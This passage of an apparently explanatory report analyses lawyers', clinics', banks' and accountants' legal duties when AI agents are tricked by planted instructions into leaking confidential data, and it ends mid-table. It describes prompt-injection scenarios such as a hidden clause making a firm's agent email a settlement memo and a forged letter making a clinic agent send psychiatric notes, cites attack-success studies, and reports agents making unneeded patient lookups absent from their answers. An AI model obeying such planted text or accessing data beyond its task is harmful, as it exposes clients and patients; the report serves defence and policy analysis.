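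### What the recipient's lawyer has to do

Suppose the memo arrives in the inbox of the opponent's lawyer, who knew nothing about the planted instruction. Model Rule 4.4(b) requires a lawyer to promptly notify the sender if the lawyer receives a document relating to the client's case and knows, or reasonably should know, that it was sent inadvertently. An unexplained privileged memo about the other side's settlement position should make the mistake obvious.

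The Model Rule leaves it to other law and the lawyer's judgement whether to stop reading the memo or return it. But California lawyers may read no more than they need to recognise that the document is privileged. In 2007 the California Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of lawyers in a case against Mitsubishi who had obtained their opponent's confidential notes and used them to question experts.

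Rule 4.4(b) fits less well if the agent uploads the memo to a stranger's server and the stranger forwards it to a lawyer, because the stranger sent it on purpose. The official comment on the rule also expressly excludes documents that the sender may have obtained improperly. The receiving lawyer would have to consult court rules, the law on stolen confidential information, and the general ban on dishonest conduct.

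### Whether the memo keeps its legal privilege

The opponent might try to use the memo in court and argue that the client lost legal privilege when the firm's agent sent it. In federal cases the starting point is Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b). Under that rule, a disclosure made in a federal proceeding does not waive legal privilege if it meets three conditions:

1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
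2. The holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error.

The second condition resembles the duty under Rule 1.6(c), but a judge decides whether it is met, and for a different purpose, so a disciplinary body's finding would not settle it. Under the third condition, according to the official note on the rule, a party need not recheck everything it has sent but must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. An alert that the agent emailed a stranger would be such a sign, and a firm that ignored it for a month would weaken its claim that the memo is privileged.

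When a tricked agent emails out a memo, the disclosure resembles an accident because the firm's own software sent it, but it also resembles a theft because an outsider deliberately caused it. If the firm calls it an accident, the three conditions apply, at least if the court accepts that the disclosure happened "in a federal proceeding". Documents handed over in discovery meet that requirement more clearly than an email that an agent sends on its own. If the disclosure falls outside the rule, the court would turn to state law or earlier case law.

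If the firm calls the leak theft, it can argue that the client never disclosed anything. Older American authorities put the risk of theft on the client, reasoning that the client could have guarded the document better. Modern courts are usually more lenient. In 1979, a federal court in Minnesota let the company Berkley keep its privilege in documents that a former employee had taken. But courts may still ask whether the privilege holder took reasonable precautions and objected promptly. So although stolen material is not "inadvertently disclosed" in the ordinary sense, the firm needs much the same evidence under either description.

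| How the opponent's lawyer got the memo | Recipient's duty | Legal privilege |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent it by mistake, with no planted instruction | Notify the firm under Rule 4.4(b) | Survives if the three conditions apply and the firm meets them |
| The opposing client planted the instruction without telling the lawyer | Notify the firm once the mistake should be apparent | Probably survives, if the firm took precautions and acted quickly |
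| A stranger took it and forwarded it | Rule 4.4(b) probably does not apply, but other law may | Usually survives, on the same conditions |
| The lawyer planted the instruction | The lawyer has already broken other rules | Very likely survives |

The defence firm can reduce the uncertainty before it starts the review. Rule 502(d) allows a federal judge to order that disclosures connected with the case will not waive legal privilege, in that case or any other. Many such orders cover documents produced in discovery, and the firm could ask for wording that also covers anything its software sends out without a lawyer's authority. A private agreement with the opponent would bind only the two sides, so someone else could still claim a waiver.

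Even if a perfect order keeps the memo out of evidence, the client's main problem remains, because the opponent still knows the client's settlement ceiling. For a settlement figure, preventing the leak matters far more than winning the privilege argument afterwards.

### Clients who confide in a chatbot

In 2026, American courts have dealt with a different kind of disclosure, in which the client typed the secret into an AI tool. In United States v. Heppner, a defendant charged with securities fraud had used a chatbot to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected. FBI agents found about 31 of these reports when they searched his home. He had also sent the reports to his lawyers, who claimed legal privilege over them.

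Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim in February. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* explains that he relied heavily on the chatbot's privacy policy. Under that policy, the company collected users' prompts and the tool's answers, could train on both, and reserved the right to disclose them to others, including government authorities. The defendant therefore could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Forwarding the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They also did not qualify as work product, a separate protection for material prepared for litigation, because his lawyers had not prepared or requested them.

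A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result that same month in Warner v. Gilbarco. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge protected her ChatGPT material as work product, treating the chatbot as a tool, not a person to whom she had disclosed it. The cases conflict less than they first appear to, partly because a party without a lawyer has to prepare her own case. Work product also generally keeps its protection unless it is disclosed to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, whereas attorney-client privilege depends more heavily on confidentiality.

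Neither decision means that a law firm loses legal privilege whenever its agent leaks a memo. Heppner chose to give information to a company whose terms allowed further disclosure. His lawyers argued that some of what he typed had come from them, but the judge held that he had waived any privilege in it by sharing it with the chatbot. In the defence firm's case, nobody at the firm or the client chose to share the memo with the opponent. The Heppner decision is more relevant to the firm's choice of product, because a consumer account whose terms let the vendor reuse or disclose prompts could weaken the claim of confidentiality even if no planted instruction ever appears.

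The firm should also warn its client, because the firm's safeguards don't cover the client's own chatbot use. If the client pastes the settlement memo into a personal chatbot to ask what it means, the opponent may later demand the conversation in discovery.

### Rules against planting an instruction

A lawyer who hides an instruction to an AI agent in a document to obtain the other side's secrets violates Model Rule 4.4(a), which forbids obtaining evidence by methods that violate a third person's legal rights. The rule's official comment mentions unwarranted intrusions into privileged relationships, including the one between lawyer and client. An instruction to fetch a settlement memo is such an intrusion, whether the lawyer hides it in white text or prints it visibly as a numbered clause.

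Rule 3.4, which protects fairness in litigation, forbids a lawyer to unlawfully alter evidence, falsify it or knowingly disobey a court's rules. A lawyer who adds instructions for an AI agent to an old maintenance contract before producing it changes a document that may be evidence, even if the instructions never fool an agent. The ban on altering evidence applies less clearly if the lawyer puts the instructions in a new letter or brief, because the lawyer is entitled to write those documents.

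Rule 8.4(c) fills much of that gap by forbidding dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation. If a lawyer deliberately hides text from people but leaves it visible to software, that is strong evidence of deceit. An open request that AI reviewers include a contract's date in their summaries would be hard to call deceitful. Visible text can still be dishonest if its author disguises an attack as an ordinary contract term, though a disciplinary body would need evidence of the author's intent.

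Rule 8.4(d) forbids conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice. It applies most directly to instructions in court filings, like the one that led a judge in Brazil to fine two lawyers under Brazilian law. Rule 8.4(a) also forbids attempting to violate the rules or violating them through someone else, so a lawyer cannot escape responsibility by having a client or outside contractor add the instructions. The rules do not bind litigants without lawyers, such as the Connecticut plaintiff, so courts must use their own powers to punish them.

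A lawyer who finds a planted instruction may also have to report its author. Rule 8.3(a) requires a lawyer to report another lawyer to the disciplinary authority when they know that the other lawyer has committed misconduct raising a substantial question about honesty or fitness to practise. Rhode Island's guidelines note that even one false citation produced by AI can be serious enough to trigger this duty. A deliberate attempt to steal a client's secrets is a much clearer case for reporting than a false citation.

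However, the duty of confidentiality limits the duty to report. Rule 8.3 does not require a lawyer to disclose information that Rule 1.6 protects, and this includes what the defence firm learned from document 4,117, because it relates to the client's case. The firm would normally ask the client for permission to report. A client close to a settlement might refuse, because an accusation against the opposing lawyer could end the negotiations.

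## What do medical and financial secrecy rules require?

Doctors, banks and accountants must also take sensible precautions against leaks, and in the United States their rules are more detailed than lawyers' ethics codes. A clinic must analyse its risks and sign a specific type of contract with its AI vendor, and both clinics and financial firms have fixed deadlines for reporting a leak. In a few countries the leak may also be a crime. German law punishes a doctor only for an intentional disclosure, while Swiss law also punishes a banker for a careless one.

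### A forged letter to a clinic

Outsiders write much of what a clinic reads, including referral letters, records and scans from other hospitals, files that patients upload, and messages through the patient portal. Suppose a patient is fighting her former husband over custody, and he wants her psychiatric records. He forges a letter from one of her earlier doctors and sends it to the clinic. The letter includes a request, in ordinary black type, to send her recent notes to a new practice at an address he controls. The clinic's agent sorts incoming letters, can open patients' charts and can message other practices.

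Clinics exchange records like this every day, so neither the paragraph nor the agent's message would look strange. A busy receptionist might fall for the same letter, but might also phone the new practice first. An agent will not make that check unless someone has built it in.

The main American law on medical secrecy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Without a patient's authorisation, providers, health plans and their vendors may use or disclose the patient's information only for treatment, payment, health care operations or another purpose the law lists, according to the law firm Groom Law Group. The forged letter imitates a request for patient information for treatment, the most routine of these purposes.

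### Analysing the risk

HIPAA's Security Rule requires a clinic to accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to electronic patient information and reduce them to a reasonable and appropriate level. That level depends on the clinic's size and technical abilities, the cost of safeguards, and the likelihood and seriousness of the harm.

For the letter-sorting agent, the clinic should write down which charts the agent can open, who writes the text it reads, and every way it can send data out. That record would make it hard to justify an agent that can message an address found only in an incoming letter. Restricting messages to practices already in the clinic's directory is a small burden and would have stopped the former husband.

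The rule also requires a clinic to protect against threats it can reasonably anticipate. Journals have published experiments on prompt injection in medical models since early 2025, so a clinic would struggle to argue in late 2026 that the threat was unforeseeable.

In January 2025 the federal health department, HHS, proposed a much stricter Security Rule that would require encryption and multi-factor login in most cases. HHS had planned to finish it by May 2026. It now lists the revision as a "long-term action" and projects July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautions that such dates are not fixed. The EHR Association, which represents record-system vendors, still objects that the proposal would make organisations follow "authoritative sources" on encryption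 and passwords without naming any (*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026). Meanwhile the existing rule remains fully enforceable, as the law firm Clark Hill points out.

Encryption and stronger logins would not have stopped the forged letter, because the agent has logged in properly and reads the chart after the system has decrypted it. A more relevant passage in the proposal's explanatory text would have organisations consider, in their risk analysis, what patient information an AI tool can access and who receives its output, and a clinic can do this now.

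### The minimum necessary standard

HIPAA generally limits the use and disclosure of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This standard does not apply when a provider requests or receives records for treatment. Clinics usually apply it internally by giving each job role access to certain kinds of records, not by reviewing each request. An agent that works for a doctor therefore tends to get access to everything the doctor can open.

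Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested agents against a stricter standard, under which an agent should look up identifying details only if its current task needs them. They gave five models clinical tasks involving 100 invented patients, along with a tool that returned details such as a patient's identity. In the many tasks that could be done without those details, three models used the tool between 11.3% and 38.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so almost only under the weakest of four written policies, and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

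Someone who checked only the agents' answers would have missed many of these lookups. Under the strictest policy, the details from 48% to 93% of the lookups did not appear in the final answer. The lookups also did not make the answers noticeably more complete.

When the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the lookup, the three models looked up the details between 3.6 and 34.6 times as often as after a plain request, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues put this claim in the user's message and did not test planted documents. A forged letter could contain the same claim, but an agent may give it less weight there than in a user's message.

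A check before each lookup largely solved the problem. A second model, which judged whether the task needed the details, blocked every unnecessary lookup that DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed and 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on task type made no errors, though it had the advantage of using the researchers' own task labels. A clinic whose agent does a few well-defined jobs could write such a rule itself. Written policies alone can also make a model too cautious. Under one such policy, Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required.

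In the custody case, such a rule would let the agent open the patient's chart to file a letter about her, but not open her psychiatric notes. HIPAA already gives clinics a starting point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, the law protects most health information equally but has stricter rules for psychotherapy notes, which clinics store separately. A clinic could keep its agent out of that store. However, the legal category does not cover diagnoses, prescriptions or treatment plans in the ordinary chart.

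HHS has revised HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs who may see and receive patient information. The revision takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* by GAO, the federal audit office. Clinics then have 180 days to comply, and longer to amend certain vendor contracts (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). They will have to answer patients' requests for their own records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension, and transfer records free of charge to health apps that patients choose.

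The shorter deadline gives clinics a reason to let agents handle these requests. But a forged request to send a chart to an app looks much like a real one, so a clinic should confirm the patient's identity through a channel the agent does not control. HHS proposed in 2021 to exempt some disclosures for care coordination from the minimum necessary standard, so clinics should also check the final text on that point.

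### Vendor contracts and breach notices

HIPAA treats a vendor that handles patient information for a clinic as a "business associate". The clinic must have a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the information and requires the vendor to safeguard it, report leaks, and hold subcontractors to the same restrictions. The vendor is also directly subject to HIPAA's Security Rule. A clinic that pastes patient records into a consumer chatbot without such a contract usually violates HIPAA even if nothing leaks.

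The contract cannot stop a planted instruction, but it can still help if the clinic uses it to require quick warning of newly found prompt injection flaws and logs of what the agent read before each message. The standard terms don't spell out either requirement.

After a leak, HIPAA presumes that a breach has occurred unless the clinic can show a low probability that someone compromised the information. The clinic has to consider at least four factors:

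- what the information was, and how easily it identifies the patient
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the clinic has reduced the risk since.

If the agent puts one patient's test result into another patient's letter, and that patient returns the letter unopened, the clinic has a good case that there is a low probability the information was compromised. It has almost no case if the agent sends psychiatric notes to a patient's hostile former husband. If the agent sends data to an unknown server in an image address, the clinic probably cannot find out whether anyone read the data. The disclosure is then presumed to be a breach, and the clinic has to give notice.

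The clinic must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. The 60 days start when the clinic learns of the breach, or when it would have with reasonable diligence, so ignoring the agent's logs does not extend the deadline. HIPAA does not require notice if the information was properly encrypted, but this exception will rarely apply here because the agent sends readable text.

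A clinic may also have to assess a breach even when information never leaves the building. HHS has said that using more information than the minimum necessary can qualify as a breach. An exception covers staff who open a record unintentionally, in good faith and within their authority, but HHS wrote it with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to an agent.

### British doctors

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to protect the patient information they hold or control against improper access, disclosure or loss at all times. It also tells them to use the minimum necessary personal information. The American Security Rule takes into account what is reasonable for a clinic's size and budget, but the GMC's duty includes no such wording. The GMC does not expect ordinary doctors to assess the security of large IT systems that a hospital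 provides for them, but this exception does not cover a general practitioner who buys an AI agent for her own practice.

UK data protection law sets a much shorter deadline than HIPAA. The practice must tell the ICO about a leak within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In the custody case the practice would have to do both.

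### Bad advice and leaked records

Most medical experiments on prompt injection have measured whether planted text makes a model give wrong answers, not whether it makes an agent leak records. The early experiments also used models their makers have since replaced.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, added text to medical images of 18 confirmed cancers to make four models report healthy organs. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions in untouched images and 89% after the attack. Some of the text was too faint or small for a person to notice easily. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for manipulation did not help GPT-4o or two of the others. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists on discs or shared servers, which are a plausible route for this attack.

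*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher figure. Attacks on three small commercial models produced unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations (94.4%). An attack designed to get thalidomide recommended in pregnancy worked in 14 of 15 attempts on three larger models, including GPT-5. But these attacks altered the patient's own messages on their way to the model, which in practice might require malicious code in the patient's browser. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often an agent would obey instructions in a referral letter.

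*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that process video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant of the four models tested, but its accuracy still fell from 80% to 45% when the attack was in text. None of these three experiments tested for leaks.

Wrong answers are a HIPAA matter too, because the Security Rule protects the integrity of patient information as well as its secrecy. A false diagnosis that an agent saves to a chart damages the record even if no outsider sees it. A clinic's risk analysis should therefore cover both leaks and false entries, but the clinic will need different safeguards for each.

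*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tests a medical program that writes reports on patients, including whether they have Covid-19. The original version had one agent with access to every tool. Kearns divided the work among several agents and limited the data and tools each could use, then attacked both versions by planting instructions in clinical notes and in reference material. Attacks through the notes succeeded 42% of the time against the original version and 25% against the divided one. For attacks through the reference material, the rate fell from 31% to 10%.

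The improvement was much greater for attacks that tried to disclose data or misuse tools, whose success rate fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. The redesigned version leaked no patient records. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis. Judging from the percentages, about 40% of attempts to change the diagnosis still worked, compared with three of the 120 other attempts. Kearns used mostly small, cheap models and grouped the attacks by goal only after the experiment, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems. The difference is to be expected, because an agent without a tool for sending records cannot send them, but a report-writing agent has to be able to write a diagnosis.

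Medical records may also be somewhat safer than legal secrets because of how models are trained. In DTap's simulated clinics, Chen and colleagues found privacy violations comparatively hard to induce, even with attacks they had refined. They think this is because developers' safety training includes many examples about privacy. That training probably includes far more warnings about revealing a diagnosis than about revealing a settlement ceiling.

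Models can still reveal patient details in ordinary answers, without sending a file anywhere. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) tested nine models and found that methods that better protected privacy tended to make answers less useful. Overall attack rates can also be misleading. *MPIB* (2026) warns that they often combine cases where a model merely follows a planted formatting instruction with cases where it gives dangerous advice.

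Screening is also harder to use in medicine, because a clinician may need a suspicious record immediately, while a law firm can usually set a suspicious contract aside for a day. In the tests for *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which treats the whole patient record as untrusted, the system gave no answer when one of two guards flagged a record.

### Banks, lenders and brokers

Financial firms also read documents from people with something to gain. A lender reads loan applications and the invoices that support them. A bank advising on a takeover reads files in a deal room, the online folder where a seller shares information about the business with possible buyers.

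In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) Safeguards Rule covers many financial businesses that are not banks, including mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that offer loans. The rule is more specific than lawyers' duty of reasonable efforts. A covered business must put a qualified person in charge of security, assess its risks in writing, limit each user to the customer information they need, oversee its vendors, and test its defences regularly. Some of these requirements do not apply to businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers. Banks follow similar guidelines from their own regulators.

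A mortgage broker must also monitor and log the activity of authorised users, including an agent that has been tricked. In the regular security tests the rule requires, the broker could plant an instruction in a mock loan application and check whether the agent sends anything out.

Brokers, investment advisers and funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have their own privacy rule, Regulation S-P. The SEC amended it in 2024, with compliance dates of 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones. Firms now need an incident response programme and must make sure that vendors report a breach to them within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. That deadline is much shorter than under HIPAA, which can allow a vendor up to 60 days.

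The main deadlines outside the legal profession are as follows:

| Rule | Who must hear about the leak | Deadline | When notice is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patients and HHS, plus local media for more than 500 residents of a state | 60 days from discovery; HHS yearly for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | Low probability of compromise, or properly encrypted data |
| UK data protection law | ICO, plus the people affected if their risk is high | 72 hours for the ICO; no undue delay for the others | Risk to people is unlikely |
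| FTC Safeguards Rule | FTC | 30 days from discovery | Fewer than 500 consumers, or encrypted data |
| SEC Regulation S-P | Affected customers | 30 days from becoming aware | An investigation finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is not reasonably likely |

These are outer limits, and firms usually have to act sooner if they can. American state laws may set other deadlines.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, raised concerns about AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. These include agents acting without human approval, exceeding what their users intended, and disclosing sensitive data. FINRA suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, recording their actions, restricting their behaviour and deciding where a person must be involved. The report creates no new legal duties, but a broker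 that ignored it would have trouble explaining to an examiner why it let an agent read customers' accounts and send email without recording either.

Both the Safeguards Rule and Regulation S-P protect individuals, so they do not cover a company's borrowing plans or the price it would pay for a rival. A bank's duty to keep such information secret usually comes from its contract with the client. In English law, that contract includes a duty of secrecy even if nobody wrote one down. The Court of Appeal recognised this duty in Tournier v National Provincial in 1924, with exceptions such as where the law compels disclosure or the customer consents.

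### Inside information about a deal

A leak about a takeover can harm people beyond the client. Suppose a bank advises a company that wants to buy a listed competitor and would pay up to $900 million. The bank's agent compares the client's valuation with documents in the seller's deal room, one of which contains a planted instruction. If the seller learns the client's limit, the client may overpay, much as the defence firm's client would in its settlement. A trader who learns it can buy the competitor's shares before the announcement and profit at the expense of the people who sell them.

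In 2016 the SEC accused three traders of hacking into the networks of two New York law firms and making almost $3 million by trading on what they learned about coming mergers. An agent that reads deal documents and can send data outside the firm might give a thief the same information without a break-in.

American brokers and investment advisers must have written policies to prevent the misuse of inside information, and they typically keep deal teams apart from traders. An agent that can search both groups' files breaks that separation.

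A leak can also force a company to announce its plans early. Under EU and UK market abuse rules, a listed company may delay publishing inside information only as long as it can keep the information confidential. Once it cannot, it must publish as soon as possible. If a planted instruction in the deal room caused a leak, the competitor could have to announce an unfinished negotiation, which might raise the price or end the deal.

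### Accountants

Accountants read invoices, receipts and bank statements that their clients' suppliers and customers wrote. A supplier that plants an instruction in an invoice might learn what the client pays the supplier's competitors, if the accountant's agent can open the whole ledger and send queries by email.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) forbids members in public practice from disclosing confidential client information without the client's specific consent, apart from listed exceptions such as a valid subpoena. The rule covers information that an accountant obtains from the client and that is not available to the public. This duty is narrower than a lawyer's, which covers information from any source. Before giving client information to an outside service provider, the accountant must either get the client's specific consent or have a confidentiality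 contract with the provider and reasonable assurance that it can prevent unauthorised release.

The international code of ethics for accountants, on which many national bodies base their own rules, requires accountants to be alert to inadvertent disclosure. Under revisions in force since December 2024, accountants are also expected to take appropriate action to protect information when they collect, use, transfer, store, share or destroy it. A suitable precaution would be for the accountant's agent to check each invoice in a session that can open only that supplier's account, and for a person to send any queries.

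### When a leak is a crime

In some countries, a professional who reveals a secret can go to prison. A leak by an AI agent is unusual under these laws because the professional normally does not want it, so whether it is an offence depends on how much fault the law requires.

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code covers doctors, lawyers, tax advisers and auditors, among others, and carries a basic penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine. It applies only to intentional disclosure, but German law also counts it as intent when a person sees a result as possible and accepts it, which is called conditional intent. A doctor who knows about prompt injection but trusts that the clinic's safeguards will work is at most negligent and commits no offence under this section. A doctor who learns that the agent has already sent records to a stranger, and leaves it running without caring whether it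 happens again, is at much greater risk of criminal liability.

Since 2017, section 203 of the German Criminal Code has let professionals share secrets with outside service providers as far as the service requires. Professionals must bind the provider to secrecy, and can commit an offence if they fail to do so and the provider then reveals a secret. German clinics therefore have a criminal-law reason to include a secrecy obligation in their contracts with AI vendors.

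Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act punishes intentional disclosure of a bank customer's secrets with up to three years in prison, or five if the offender profits. Negligent disclosure carries a fine of up to 250,000 francs. So a Swiss banker who carelessly lets an agent read loan applications while it has access to customer files and email could commit an offence without foreseeing a leak. Article 321 of the Swiss Criminal Code, which applies to doctors and lawyers, covers only intentional disclosure.

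US federal law makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's tax information. They also face a civil penalty of $250 for each unauthorised disclosure, generally capped at $10,000 a year, even if they did not act knowingly or recklessly.

| Professional | Discloses on purpose | Knows of the risk and accepts it | Is merely careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| German doctor or lawyer | Crime | Crime | No crime under section 203 |
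| Swiss doctor or lawyer | Crime | Crime | No crime under article 321 |
| Swiss banker | Crime | Crime | Fine of up to 250,000 francs |
| American tax preparer | Crime | Probably a crime, as recklessness | Civil penalty only |

Negligence under Swiss law depends on what a careful person in the banker's position would have done, so a banker who has never heard of prompt injection may still be negligent. But in Germany, a doctor who never thought of the danger lacks the intent that section 203 requires, even if the doctor could easily have found out about it.

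The attacker, if identified, is easier to convict. In the American custody case, the former husband meant to obtain the records and forged a letter to get them. HIPAA's criminal provision allows up to five years in prison for knowingly obtaining patient information under false pretences.

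## Do the present rules fit this threat?

The present rules clearly apply to a lawyer whose agent leaks a client confidence. But they give little guidance on how much protection is enough, often do not bind the person who planted the instruction that caused the leak, and impose few duties on the company that made the agent. Some lawyers and bar officials think the existing duties are adequate. Others want rules about the documents that AI tools read, specific technical duties, or more responsibility for vendors.

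### The case for keeping the existing duties

California's ethics committee decided against rewriting the rules after its working group watched live demonstrations of AI agents, according to *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), a report to the state bar's trustees. The committee accepts that it may eventually have to amend the rules, but it prefers to explain current duties through guidance and official comments until AI raises issues that existing rules do not adequately address.

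The best argument for relying on broad duties is that they can cover tricks nobody predicted. Connecticut's courts adopted a rule on AI in June 2026, and Judge Spader acknowledged two months later that hidden instructions in filings were "hardly imagined at the time". He could still punish Elliott, because litigants owe the court candour and good faith and a court has inherent power to protect its proceedings. A detailed list of forbidden AI practices written that June would probably have left out hidden instructions.

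Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, also prefers existing duties to a separate AI rule, which would depend on a definition that soon goes out of date. But Morris, a large-firm partner writing in a personal capacity, wants the official comments to list concrete controls for agents, including limits on what an agent may do, testing, and a lawyer's approval before any important outside message.

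### Rules that look only at the output

Most AI rules for lawyers respond to invented case citations. Judge Spader pointed out that such citations are a danger in the AI's output, whereas Elliott had created a different danger by tampering with its input. Berman quotes him as saying that Connecticut's duty to verify AI output "leaves this one untouched". Lee and Wood argue that most AI policies now in force have the same weakness.

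Checking the output is even less useful against a leak, because the output may contain no mistakes. If the defence firm's agent emails the settlement memo while reviewing the production, its summary of the production can still be accurate and all its citations real.

California's first draft of its comment on competence would have required lawyers to verify "any output" they used for a client, LawNext (2026) reported. According to the State Bar of California, the committee widened this in June, after public comments, to professional judgement over all aspects of the technology's use, including inputs. The revision partly fixes the draft's focus on outputs. But lawyers could easily take "inputs" to mean their own prompts and uploads, without thinking about who wrote an uploaded document. A few more words in the comment would make clear that they should consider this too.

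The duty of confidentiality has always required lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent disclosure, whether or not it happens through output, so the criticism also goes too far if it is aimed at the rules as a whole. The gap is in the AI rules and office policies, where a busy lawyer is likely to look first.

Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, complains that the rules' first draft never mentioned agents, although the state's Supreme Court had asked about them. Stephens, who works for a company that sells services to lawyers, argues that a lawyer who checks only an agent's final product may miss errors made along the way, but one who retraces every step has to redo the work. One outcome he describes is an exception for agents that would require only a thorough check of the final output.

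That exception would be a mistake for confidentiality, because it would excuse a firm that checked an excellent summary after the memo had already leaked. The dilemma is also less serious for leaks than for legal reasoning, because a lawyer can prevent a leak without following the agent's reasoning, by controlling which files the agent can open and where it can send data.

### A ban on the dangerous combination

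A specific technical rule could forbid lawyers from using an agent that, in the same session, reads untrusted documents, can open a client's file and can send information out. California's guidance comes close by barring agents from sending client information externally without safeguards and human review.

Such a rule would be easy to understand and fairly easy to enforce. Lawyers already follow a similar rule for clients' funds, which they must keep in a separate account. A lawyer who mixes those funds with the firm's own breaks the rule even if no client loses money, so nobody has to estimate the chance of theft. In the same way, an investigator could check an agent's settings to see whether it had access to both email and the client's file.

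However, some outbound channels do not appear in the settings. In the EchoLeak demonstration, data left Copilot through one of Microsoft's own preview services, which no law firm could have been expected to know about. Punishing a firm for an unknown channel would be unfair, but if the rule excused unknown channels, a disciplinary body would again have to ask what a reasonable lawyer would have found. The ban therefore makes more sense as a default that a firm may depart from only if it can justify doing so.

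### More responsibility for vendors

The ethics rules leave lawyers responsible for client data, although a vendor knows far more than a law firm about how data can leave its product and can fix a flaw once for every customer. Microsoft closed the routes used in the EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak demonstrations, which its customers could not have done themselves. The Colorado Bar Association's AI task force, whose report is in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026), reminds lawyers that they remain responsible for data a vendor handles for them. Insurance may help pay for an incident but does not change who is responsible, and the task force warns that insurers are still working out how to cover AI.

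HIPAA's Security Rule binds a clinic's vendors directly, which shows that the law can do more. California's legislature has also considered a bill on AI agents in general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned in its analysis, *SB 1106* (2026), that agents have to use tools safely and respect legal boundaries, as well as produce accurate output. That reasoning is closer to the problem of untrusted documents than a duty to check citations is.

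A bar association cannot impose such duties because it has no authority over software companies. Legislatures would have to impose them, or firms would have to negotiate them into their contracts. A vendor also cannot know that document 4,117 came from an opponent, or that the settlement ceiling is more sensitive than the date of an inspection. It can build access lists for each matter, but only the firm can fill them in.

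### A summary that leaves something out

Suppose clause 14 makes the defence firm's agent omit a failed safety inspection from its summary, and the client settles on worse terms as a result. No client confidence has left the firm, so the duty of confidentiality does not apply. The firm may have breached its duty of competence if it relied on the summary without reading the important documents. But a lawyer can verify every sentence of a summary without noticing what is missing. To catch such an omission, the firm would have to read a sample of the documents itself or screen them before the agent reads them.

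This harm was foreseeable by late 2026. Lee and Wood report that in November 2025 Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, asked, as a thought exercise, whether litigants would try prompt injection on courts' AI tools. After the Connecticut decision, Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advised litigators to check discovery material as well as filings for invisible text.

If the opponent's lawyer wrote the clause, the bar can discipline that lawyer. If the opponent wrote it alone, the judge can still impose sanctions, as Judge Spader did. The client might also ask a court to undo the settlement for fraud, but would have to prove that the clause changed the summary and that the summary changed the deal.

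### A memo that reaches the opponent

If the agent emails the settlement memo to the opponent, the firm has probably failed to make reasonable efforts, unless it had a good reason for leaving the agent able to send email. The firm would have a weak defence in arguing that nobody has confirmed a theft of client confidences by this method, because researchers have demonstrated every step of such a theft in products that professionals use. That argument would have been stronger a year earlier, before courts and law firms began warning about incoming documents.

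A court can sanction an opponent who planted the instruction and disqualify a lawyer who took part, but no remedy will make the opponent forget the $2.4 million figure. If a stranger planted the instruction, someone has to identify the stranger before a court can sanction them.

The client fares worse if the firm was careful. Suppose the firm had turned off email and images, and the memo leaked through a flaw that only the vendor could have found. The firm has met its duty of reasonable efforts, the vendor's contract may limit what the vendor has to pay, and the attacker is unknown, so the client may have nobody to recover the loss from. A legal duty on vendors could fill this gap, which better rules for lawyers cannot do.

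### A price that reaches the wrong team

In the third case, the agent copies the bidder's price from the takeover file into a summary for the litigation team. The firm owes the bidder a duty of confidentiality but may not have broken it. An official comment on Model Rule 1.6 lets lawyers in one firm share client information in the course of their practice, unless the client has asked them to confine it to particular lawyers. The firm has clearly broken its duty if the bidder made such a request, or if the price is passed on to the company in the lawsuit. English law is stricter about information moving within a firm.

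The firm would struggle to argue that this leak was unforeseeable, because California's guidance specifically warns that agents may disclose information across matters. There may be no attacker to pursue, since an agent can make this mistake even if no one has planted an instruction.

Each proposal would help in some of these cases and do little in others:

| Proposal | Skewed summary | Emailed memo | Price in the wrong matter |
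|---|---|---|---|
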